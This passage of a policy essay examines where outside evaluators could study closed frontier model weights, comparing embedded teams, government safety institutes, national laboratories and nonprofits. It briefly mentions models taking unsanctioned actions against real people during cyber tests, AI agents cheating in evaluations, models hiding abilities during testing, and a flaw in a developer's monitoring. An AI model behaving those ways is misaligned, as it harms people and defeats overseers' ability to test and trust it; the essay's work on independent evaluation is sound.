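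None of this stops the developer from ending the visit. Amodei's essay compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Charnock and colleagues also compare them to inspectors at nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. In the US, a company cannot slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present, so production stops if the inspector leaves. Anthropic, by contrast, can keep training models if METR leaves.

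Law could narrow the difference. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, but that is weaker than requiring them to admit a particular auditor. Under a voluntary arrangement, the possibility of losing access could influence what evaluators write, even if no one threatens to withdraw it. Evaluators may also worry about being sued for breach of contract.

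Continuous access helps protect evaluators' independence. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators can invite them when it expects a good report. A permanent team is also there when the developer expects a bad one, and people would notice if the developer removed it.

### When the other side runs the machines

Courts have long had to let one party examine material that the other cannot safely hand over. In US patent cases, experts may inspect source code on the owner's secured computers, at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They cannot take copies away, and the owner logs each inspection. This method protects the code well enough that opponents in a lawsuit use it.

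*The New York Times v. OpenAI* shows how outsiders can lose work stored on a developer's machines. The newspaper sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and OpenAI provided virtual machines on which the newspaper's experts could search its training data for copied articles. In a letter to the court dated 20 November 2024, lawyers for the Times and the Daily News wrote that OpenAI's engineers had erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI had recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the plaintiffs could not use it to show where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. They had to repeat a lot of work. The lawyers added that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional.

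OpenAI's lawyers gave a different account in their reply two days later. They wrote that the plaintiffs had requested a configuration change to one machine, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a single drive. They said the drive was meant only for temporary storage, and that there was no reason to think any files were actually lost.

The two sides disagreed about who was responsible and how much damage was done. But by both accounts, the evidence was on a machine that OpenAI administered, and a technical change there disrupted the other side's work. An evaluator embedded at a company and using its equipment is in a similar position, but usually can't appeal to a judge. An accident could ruin weeks of research, and the evaluators might be unable to tell it from interference.

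The evaluators could take some inexpensive precautions, such as keeping their results on storage inside the building that only they can erase. At the end of each day, they could also compute a digital fingerprint of each file and send it to their own organisation. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals almost nothing about a large file's contents but changes if anyone alters the file. It would therefore prove that a file had changed, though it would not recover lost data. The same method can show that a checkpoint is the one the evaluators tested last week. It can confirm that the developer gave them the right checkpoint to begin with only if the developer's other systems record the same fingerprint when they load the model.

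Logs need similar treatment. If the developer keeps the only record of what the evaluators asked for and what its monitoring system detected, it could later change or lose that record. Giving the evaluators a continuously updated, read-only copy would make it much harder for either to go unnoticed.

### Publishing what the developer refused

Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will document its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions. A shared format should make visits easier to compare. Readers could see, for example, that one team had to accept a ban on results from internal models while another did not.

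Besides editorial control, Charnock and colleagues, citing the Forum, say evaluators should disclose and manage their conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties or payment that depends on the result. Transluce does well on payment because it accepts none from OpenAI. Its editorial control has exceptions for redactions and internal-only models, but it has announced them in advance, so the public can weigh them.

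Disclosure discourages unreasonable refusals, because the developer has to expect questions about them. How much a reader can learn from any one refusal depends on how often honest developers refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader sees a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious problem. The evaluators ask for some internal logs. A developer with a problem would refuse 80% of the time, and one without a problem would refuse 20% of the time. After a refusal, the chance of a hidden problem is

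(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

The refusal has tripled the reader's estimate of the chance that the developer has a problem. But if the logs were full of trade secrets, and a developer without a problem would also refuse 80% of the time, the estimate would stay at 10%. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report are closer to this second case. Anthropic gave a commercial reason that would apply whether or not the evidence was flattering, so readers cannot infer much from the omission.

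Disclosure is therefore more useful when the grounds for refusal are narrow. Amodei's September proposal would let a developer redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is still a wide category at a company whose research methods are its main asset. Someone other than the developer could check whether each redaction fits the permitted grounds. In Transluce's case, the Safety and Security Committee could do this because it will have the full report, although it is part of the OpenAI Foundation's own board. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators take particularly serious concerns to a government body if the developer's own oversight has failed.

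Delayed publication is a separate difficulty. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before findings are published, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use. If the finding concerns a model that OpenAI is about to launch, a delay of a few weeks could mean that the public reads about it after the launch. A fixed maximum delay would help, as would publishing the date the evaluators delivered their report.

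A list of refused requests also leaves out everything the evaluators did not know to ask for. METR could not have requested records of a flaw nobody had noticed, and it found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only by working with the system. The missing Slack access therefore matters more than it might seem, because browsing shows evaluators what to request. If they have to name each document in advance, they may have every request approved and still miss the problem.

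## Would developers trust a government safety institute with their weights?

A government safety institute has its own premises, staff and public funding, whereas evaluators inside a developer's offices depend on the developer for desks, computers and permission to stay. Developers already let these institutes test models before release, but depositing weights with one would require much more trust, because the institute belongs to a government that may want to use the model, restrict it or punish the company that made it.

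### What the institutes can reach today

The UK's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The US centre, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the US Commerce Department.

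The table adds details from the AI Security Institute, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, and a minister's evidence to Parliament in July 2026 (reported in eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*). A dash means access is unconfirmed.

| What the developer provides | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | From Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI | From Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements of May 2026, and from earlier partners |
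| Versions with weaker or no safeguards | From OpenAI, including "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse harmful requests | Frequently |
| Non-public safeguards | Tools and safeguard details from Anthropic and OpenAI | Successive versions of Anthropic's filters against harmful requests |
| Activations | — | — |
| Weights on the institute's own machines | — | — |

A developer can provide everything in the first three rows without giving the institute a copy of the weights. It runs the helpful-only version on its own servers and gives the institute a login. This is still black-box access, however sensitive the model is. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no white-box work by outsiders on a closed model, so the institutes were probably not routinely studying activations before then.

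News reports can give the impression that developers hand over their weights. When the Commerce Department announced the May agreements, ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* described the companies as handing over new models for testing. That description could also fit giving testers a login, and NIST's announcement does not specify where the weights are kept during a test. AISI and Singapore's AI safety institute have both taken part in enclave trials, but a successful trial does not commit a developer to depositing its best model.

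Even the existing access is voluntary. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies, though Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons. Around the same time, AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An enclave in London would not have solved this problem, because Anthropic could have declined to send its weights.

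### What an institute offers as a host

The case for a government host is strongest for research in which both sides have secrets. Suppose government biologists want to know how much a model could help a hostile state make a pathogen more dangerous. They may need to ask questions that reveal what the government knows about such weapons, or fine-tune the model on classified data. Hosting the weights at a classified government site would let them do this without sending secret material to the developer's servers.

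CAISI already has part of what this would take. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government can take part. TRAINS, a taskforce of specialists from several agencies, gives regular feedback. These evaluators and specialists may know about threats that developers and university researchers aren't allowed to hear about.

An institute also has no model to sell. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI when he was prime minister, told The Star that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A public body can study a risk because it matters to the public, even if no customer would pay for the work.

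Developers also benefit from the institutes' expertise. CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of a session and impersonated the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to Burges Salmon. This is a good reason for developers to keep working with the institutes, but it is weaker evidence that an institute should hold weights, because the attack relied partly on ordinary flaws in the software around the model.

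### Too little money for a secure site

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Hosting an enclave would use up a large part of that. The draft SL5 standard requires two vetted people on site at all times. Covering both posts around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, more than eight full-time jobs before holidays and sick leave. If CAISI hired ten people at $200,000 each, a figure invented for illustration, it would spend a fifth of its budget on them before buying any hardware. A less strict site would cost less, and AISI could more easily afford one.

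The host also has to keep the models contained, and AISI has had trouble with this. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests, and that AISI then changed its procedures.

More money could fix these problems, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more funding and support. But a government can raise a budget one year and cut it the next, while the weights need guarding for as long as the copy exists.

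### A mandate that can change

The US institute began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026, it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's remit changed along with its name in 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security. It directed the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The centre would also compare American and foreign systems and defend US interests against "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

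Much of the practical work survived. The centre stayed within NIST and kept signing voluntary agreements and testing models. Its list of risks is not exhaustive, and its current website, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, features research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. A team studying hidden goals might therefore still be welcome, but it could not count on remaining a priority under the next secretary.

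It matters more to developers that CAISI renegotiated its old agreements to fit its new instructions. A company that dislikes the new terms can close the institute's account if it provides only remote access, but if it had deposited its weights, it would have to negotiate while the government held them. A deposit agreement should therefore require the institute to delete its copy if its mandate or controlling department changes, unless the developer agrees to continue.

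The centre's leadership has been even less stable. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter that the administration removed the AI researcher Collin Burns four days after he became head in April. Khanna said many people attributed this to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Khanna calls this a resignation in one passage and cites reports of an ouster in another. The director of NIST then took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

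Control of the centre has also moved closer to the president. In October the administration planned to have three senior officials there report to two White House officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. Some people told ABC News that this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry.

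Political control would affect outside researchers most through decisions about publication. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order on AI. The pause came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd, a Republican like the president, questioned the White House about the reported pause in a published letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

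The pause was not complete, as in the following weeks the centre assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and published an assessment of another, Kimi K3, with AISI. Khanna complained that its reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. By November, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. There can be sound security reasons for withholding the details of a cyberattack, but a centre that answers to the White House could apply the same order to the outside researchers it hosts.

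### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Developers have recently seen what can happen when a company has a dispute with the US government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier's products from its systems on security grounds.

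Anthropic sued, and two courts reached opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

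Neither designation gave the Pentagon any right to Anthropic's weights. But the dispute was about who controls how a model behaves, and a copy of the weights would give the government much of that control. Its engineers could fine-tune the model to stop refusing certain tasks, and Anthropic could not update the copy or switch it off. A company that refuses to let the military use its model in certain ways would take a risk by leaving the weights in another agency's building.

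### Does this tell developers anything about a civilian institute?

CAISI is a small scientific body in the Commerce Department, so the Pentagon's conduct is not automatically evidence about CAISI. The Pentagon used a procurement power against a supplier, while CAISI buys no weapons and works through voluntary agreements. CAISI has also handled models that lack safeguards for some time, and developers keep supplying them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements with CAISI in May 2026, well into Anthropic's feud with the administration.

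Those signatures are weaker evidence of trust than they appear. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that early government access can bring a company commercial advantages, and that a company just designated a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse.

The Commerce Department's conduct is more relevant than the Pentagon's. On 12 June 2026 Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The two sides disagreed about how serious a flaw in the models' safeguards was. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because it could not easily comply otherwise. According to ITPro, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered officials more early access. So the department that would be custodian of the weights has already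 used its powers to stop a developer from selling a model, and the developer offered the government more access while trying to get the order lifted.

People disagree about the motive for the export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an opinion piece, treats them as a continuation of the feud over military use and doubts that the model had alarmed officials much. If that is right, companies that are out of favour with the administration face the most danger. Even a developer on good terms with it would have to consider whether the relationship would last for as long as the institute held its weights.

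Even if the institute's scientists are entirely trustworthy, the problem remains that they take instructions from people who have other aims. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement directed CAISI to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and to collaborate with BIS, the bureau that enforces export controls. NIST's current list of the centre's duties no longer mentions BIS but still includes the defense and intelligence coordination, and the May agreements let evaluators from across the government take part. A written promise that only the safety team will use the weights is less reassuring if the team's superiors can replace its director in four days.

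Courts offer developers some protection, as the California ruling shows that a judge may stop the government from punishing a company for what it says. But a ruling takes months, by which time the weights could have been copied, since that takes only hours. No court can then guarantee that every copy has been deleted.

A TEE would reduce the trust required. It would protect well against a curious employee but less well against the state, which could have the time, equipment and specialists to physically attack hardware in its own building. A cautious developer would therefore keep the decryption key, send only the model the project needs and insist on deletion afterwards. Even on those terms, a company in open conflict with the administration would have good reason to refuse an American institute.

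AISI does not answer to the Pentagon or to Lutnick, so most of this evidence does not count against it. But it must obey its own government, and it depends on companies that Washington can restrict.

### Could academics and foreign researchers get in?

A government host can admit people from outside government. CAISI's mandate covers agreements with private evaluators as well as developers, and its own evaluations are mostly meant to be unclassified, so a university team could study a model without seeing classified information. Classified work would exclude most academics and nearly all foreigners, because everyone present needs a clearance.

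An institute could run two rooms. Academics would work in the first with public data, under ordinary background checks, and staff with security clearances would work in the second with classified data. Each room would need its own copy of the weights, or the two groups would have to take turns on the same machines and wipe them in between. The institute would also need to keep classified findings from influencing what the academics may publish, which is difficult when the same officials review both the findings and the academics' papers.

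Nationality would still be a problem in the unclassified room. The June order applied to "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. If an American institute had been hosting Fable 5 for outside research at the time, a foreign doctoral student at a US university would have had to stop work immediately. The order did not last, but an interruption of several weeks could end a research project, and team leaders might choose colleagues by nationality to avoid that risk.

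The British and American institutes once planned to make such cooperation easier. The AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The joint work on Kimi K3 shows that some cooperation continues, but anyone can download that model's weights. Closed American models are harder to share. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until developers know whether it does, no American developer can safely promise AISI a copy of its weights.

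Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the June order led some other governments to doubt whether they could rely on the US, and Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that it had strengthened demands for "AI sovereignty". A US-hosted enclave that admits foreign researchers would help ease those doubts only if its admission rules could withstand the next dispute.

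### Would an institute be fair to other evaluators?

AISI and CAISI evaluate models themselves, so other evaluators would be working in an enclave run by an organisation that does similar work. Suppose the institute has reported that a model does not hide its abilities during tests, and an outside team then asks for two weeks in the enclave to look for hidden abilities in the activations. If the team finds any, the institute will have missed them. The institute would decide when the team gets machine time, could read its research plan in advance and, as output reviewer, would see the result before anyone else.

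The institute could limit an outside team's work by delaying its access. The June executive order provides for a voluntary government review of up to 30 days, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). If outsiders had to do their work within the same period, a three-week delay would leave them nine days. They would lose that time even if the institute gave a good reason for the delay, such as urgent work of its own.

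Political influence, as well as competition, could make an institute a poor host. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines independent auditors as free from both commercial and political influence. A government institute easily meets the first condition, but the American one has had difficulty with the second in 2026. The paper recommends private auditors, partly so that the public does not have to rely entirely on governments for expertise and capacity. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and whose standards would need government approval. The government would then help decide who is competent without running every test or owning the facility where the tests are run.

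Regulatory powers would make hosting even harder. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what evaluators learn against them. AISI is not a regulator at present, but the minister who gave evidence in July said legislation could eventually form part of the British approach. A law could let AISI insist on access, and developers might then volunteer less.

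An institute that wanted to host other evaluators could put the enclave under a manager who has no part in the institute's own evaluations. It could reserve a fixed share of machine time for outsiders, publish waiting times, and set a deadline for reviewing results. An appeal against a refusal would have to go to someone outside both the institute and the ministry that controls it.

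## What would a national laboratory add, and whom would it shut out?

A national laboratory already has guarded buildings, very large computers, and networks with no connection to the internet, all of which a safety institute would struggle to pay for. The US Department of Energy oversees 17 of these laboratories, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, maintain the country's nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is part of the department.

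A laboratory has the hardware that an institute largely lacks. But an institute employs specialists in testing AI, while most of a laboratory's scientists work on other subjects and use AI as a tool.

### Who runs a laboratory?

At almost all the American national laboratories, the government owns the land, buildings and machines, and a contractor employs the scientists and manages the site. The contractor at Los Alamos is Triad National Security, which the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System set up to run the laboratory. If an enclave were placed at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy would host it and Triad would run it.

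Having a contractor run the laboratory would probably give a developer only limited protection from political pressure. Contractor employees are not civil servants, so a new energy secretary has less direct control over them than the commerce secretary has over CAISI. But the energy department decides what work the laboratory does, pays for nearly all of it, and can give the contract to someone else, so the contractor is unlikely to risk losing it to protect an AI company's weights from the government.

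### How OpenAI's o3 reached Los Alamos

The clearest public case of a closed model's weights moving to a national laboratory began with an agreement in January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its "o-series" reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. According to Vox, an OpenAI representative arrived that May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. By 28 August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

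Researchers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine for national security research, such as studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Vox reports that the researchers type questions to the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

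OpenAI, a leading developer, was therefore willing to put its weights in a government building, on a network it could not reach from its own offices. The decision was easier than it would be for an unreleased model, because this one was already on sale. OpenAI also stood to gain, because it wanted to work with the laboratories.

Venado's users, however, are staff of the weapons laboratories, who use the model to study plutonium rather than study the model itself. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos describes any access for outside evaluators, or any way for users to read the model's activations. The case is good evidence that a laboratory can take physical custody of weights, but it doesn't show whether a developer would let independent researchers examine them there.

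The public accounts also don't explain who holds the decryption key or how OpenAI could confirm that the laboratory had deleted its copy. An isolated network makes it harder to control the key and to confirm deletion. With an ordinary TEE, the developer's system can check the hardware's signed statement over the internet before it releases the key. On an isolated network, the developer would need a key device inside the building and an employee with a security clearance to look after it. That employee could tell colleagues very little about how the laboratory was using the model.

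### What followed in 2026

Company AI has since become a larger part of the laboratories' work. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy leads, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The mission is meant to speed up research with AI, and Vox describes it as a $320 million initiative. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who once worked at Livermore, told Scientific American that the department was a sensible choice: "It has labs, it has computers."

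In July 2026 Livermore announced that it would lead 10 Genesis projects and take part in 19 others, according to Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory and opposes much of its weapons work. The group objects that the announcement omitted each project's funding and facilities, and it wants the government to name the companies involved. A company can take part in Genesis by offering remote access, so the number of projects is not evidence that other developers have handed over closed weights, though Genesis may well bring more company models into the laboratories.

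The laboratories also want to build models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August 2026 factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, proposes using the laboratory's experimental data, including results from weapons tests, to create "frontier-class AI models". Congress has already given the department $150 million to develop AI models with industry, as the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) explains in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*.

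A developer could therefore be leaving its weights with a future competitor, at least for government work. The same factsheet lists evaluating AI's reliability, safety and security among the laboratory's aims, so some of its scientists might welcome an enclave. The developer would still want a rule barring anyone who builds models for the laboratory from working in the enclave.

### Tests that only cleared people can run

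The best reason to use a national laboratory is research on weapons. Suppose a model gives a detailed answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. A university team probably couldn't tell whether the answer was right. A weapons designer could, but US law keeps the relevant information secret, so the designer can't type a realistic question into a company's website or assess the answer on an ordinary computer.

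Putting the weights on a classified machine would solve this, just as it would at a safety institute. The designer's colleagues could also search the activations for knowledge that the model's replies did not reveal. The laboratories have unusually good secret material for this kind of evaluation, including data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. Some of it is so sensitive that Los Alamos keeps it on magnetic tapes rather than on a network.

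Many tests of weapons risk don't need the weights. Before the Venado agreement, Los Alamos National Laboratory planned an experiment with OpenAI to find out how much ChatGPT-4o helped experts carry out a standard biology procedure. The team chose safe tasks and materials as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Los Alamos was the evaluator and contributed its biologists and their workbenches.

Classified computers also exist outside the laboratories. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's AI cloud in data centres the government has accredited for secret intelligence work. If such clouds become common, a government team that only needs to keep its prompts secret could rent one. The main reasons to use a laboratory would then be its weapons experts and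 data, which a cloud company can't supply.

### Would the weights be safer there?

Armed guards and isolated networks would make a laboratory a difficult target for most thieves. CSIS suggests that the laboratory's nuclear work could also deter foreign states. A state that wanted only a company's weights might appear to be spying on the nuclear arsenal, and the US might retaliate much more severely than it would for ordinary commercial theft.

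The same confusion could be dangerous if the attack went ahead. CSIS warns that the US could misread commercial espionage as preparation for something worse, and that a theft could escalate into a confrontation between states. The developer would benefit from the deterrent, but everyone else would share this risk, which an enclave at a university would not create.

Protection also depends on where in the laboratory the weights are kept. Weapons systems run on closed networks, but CSIS says the research systems around them often include shared data stores and cloud tools with weaker defences. Even the closed networks are not immune to attack. A developer should therefore assess the particular machine and room, because a safety project on an unclassified computer would not have the protection of the weapons network.

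CSIS also expects attackers who find the laboratories too hard to breach to target the laboratories' partners instead. It gives the example of Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that used stolen login keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. Those partners would include the developer, whose own copy of the weights would be no safer than before. A laboratory would also offer no protection against its owner, the federal government, which matters to any company that has followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

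### Who could not get in?

Classified work would exclude most outside researchers, as it would at a safety institute. The US normally grants the necessary security clearances only to its citizens, and some Americans don't want the government to investigate their private lives. Those who do apply often wait months.

Delay is a particular problem in AI because new models appear quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a clearance takes eight months and a developer replaces its best model every four months. A team that applied the day a model came out would enter the laboratory when the model's second successor appeared. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping a list of researchers who already have clearances. But many cleared researchers work for the government or its contractors, so they would be less independent of the host than a university team.

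Publication would also be slow, because outside researchers would need reviewers to clear a paper for public release. The laboratory's announcement about Venado went through such a review, and its number, LA-UR-25-28766, begins with the abbreviation for "Los Alamos Unlimited Release". If the reviewers found secret information in a paper, the researchers might not be allowed to describe what the reviewers had removed. METR, by contrast, was able to list much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its report.

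Secrecy can even stop a developer from fixing a problem. If a cleared team discovered that a model could reveal part of a weapon design, most of the developer's engineers could not learn the details. Cleared employees like those at OpenAI could give them a general instruction, such as to block a certain kind of question, but the engineers would have trouble checking that the fix worked.

Other research on Venado has also given way to weapons work. Scientists at first used o3 there for many subjects, but a number of projects were cut off when Los Alamos moved the machine to the secure network, as it had always planned to do, according to Vox. An outside safety team would probably have a weaker claim to machine time than the laboratory's own scientists, and would need a written guarantee that the host could not reclassify the computer during a study.

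### A bill that would require developers to take part

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have proposed making the Department of Energy responsible for testing advanced AI. They introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Its main provisions are:

- Within 90 days, the department would set up a programme to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
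- Developers would have to give the energy secretary, on request, whatever the programme needed. This "may include" computer code, training data and model weights.
- A developer that did not comply could not release its system, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.
- The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill would let the secretary demand weights but would not require every developer to deposit them, and the department could still run many tests remotely. The duty to take part covers companies starting a training run, so the secretary could apparently ask for a model's weights before its release. The bill does not name the national laboratories, but the department would probably use them because they have its largest computers.

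For evaluators, the main attraction is that a developer could no longer respond to a damaging report by refusing access the next time. The bill also tells the department to arrange independent assessments by third parties "to the extent feasible". But those assessments would be classified, so the evaluators would need clearances, and the department would decide who could take part. The department would send formal reports to the companies and recommendations to Congress, but would not have to publish either.

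Developers would have good reason to worry about giving the department their weights. The bill has no rules on how the department should guard the weights, who else in government could use them, or when it must delete them. It also requires the department to prepare options for controlling superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization", so a company could reasonably fear that a copy handed over for testing would make it easier for the government to take over the technology later. Strict limits on use and a deadline for deletion would make the bill more acceptable to developers without weakening the tests.

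The bill has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day the senators introduced it. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026, but they have sponsored several together and it may have been another one. Later that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress as unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

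### A guarded room without classified work

Like a safety institute, a laboratory could avoid most of this exclusion by keeping a separate guarded room for unclassified work. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose guarded rooms for evaluators, built like those governments use for secret intelligence. They would put the rooms near AI companies and universities, and perhaps reuse secure rooms that some universities already have. They don't know how much this would slow the work, and say it could be anywhere from 20% to a factor of ten.

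Their proposal weakens the argument for a national laboratory, because it would provide much of the same physical security in places researchers can reach more easily. A laboratory would still have larger computers and experienced guards. NNSA (2026) has announced two new supercomputers for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision. According to Vox, one will serve weapons research and the other less classified science. The one for less classified science would be the better place to try an enclave for outsiders.

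Foreign researchers could still have difficulty there. A US government site can restrict visitors by nationality even when the work is not secret, and another order like the one against Anthropic's models in June 2026 could interrupt a project. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that when officials partly lifted that order two weeks later, they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A laboratory that wanted an international team would need permission for each member before the project began.

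### How the Swiss centre differs

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano is also a national facility with very large machines, but it belongs to a university, ETH Zurich, and serves academics and companies. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 2,500 nodes, or individual computers. *Beyond Pre-Training* describes a trial that reserves about a dozen of them for users who want to run their own AI services.

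Each project gets a "self-managed sandbox". The centre records who belongs to the project and how much computing it may use. The members list the software they want in an online repository, and an automatic system installs it in their part of the cluster. They don't have to ask staff to set up each tool. Interpretability researchers often write new software as a study develops, so this would suit them much better than a machine with a fixed list of approved programs.

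The sandboxes keep projects apart, but the centre's administrators still control the cluster and can normally read what is running on it. A developer therefore could not rely on today's sandboxes to keep its weights secret from the host. The environments CSCS is planning for patient records would have to solve this problem, but they are still in development.

The Alps nodes have no disks, which would help protect the weights. Restarting a node after a session would erase any weights held only in its memory. But the centre can also connect the nodes to storage that survives a restart, and any weights stored there would need to be encrypted with a key that the centre did not hold.

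An American laboratory could adopt the most useful part of the Swiss design on an unclassified machine by letting visiting teams choose and manage their own software while its staff guarded the building. The developer could supply the key and agree in advance which results might leave. That would open the laboratory to many researchers who could never work on Venado, but they would not have the secret data that makes a weapons laboratory unusual.

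## Could a neutral nonprofit hold weights for everyone?

A nonprofit could admit researchers whom a national laboratory would turn away, and it would not sell models or answer to a government minister. But a nonprofit could keep the weights, supply the software that manages an enclave, or evaluate the models, and these are different roles. Nonprofits already write enclave software and evaluate models, but none is publicly known to hold the weights of a closed frontier model (one close to the most capable available).

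| Body | What it does | Weights it is known to hold |
|---|---|---|
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Lets researchers study large models on shared machines | Only those of models anyone can download |
| OpenMined | Writes PySyft, software for managing enclaves | None |
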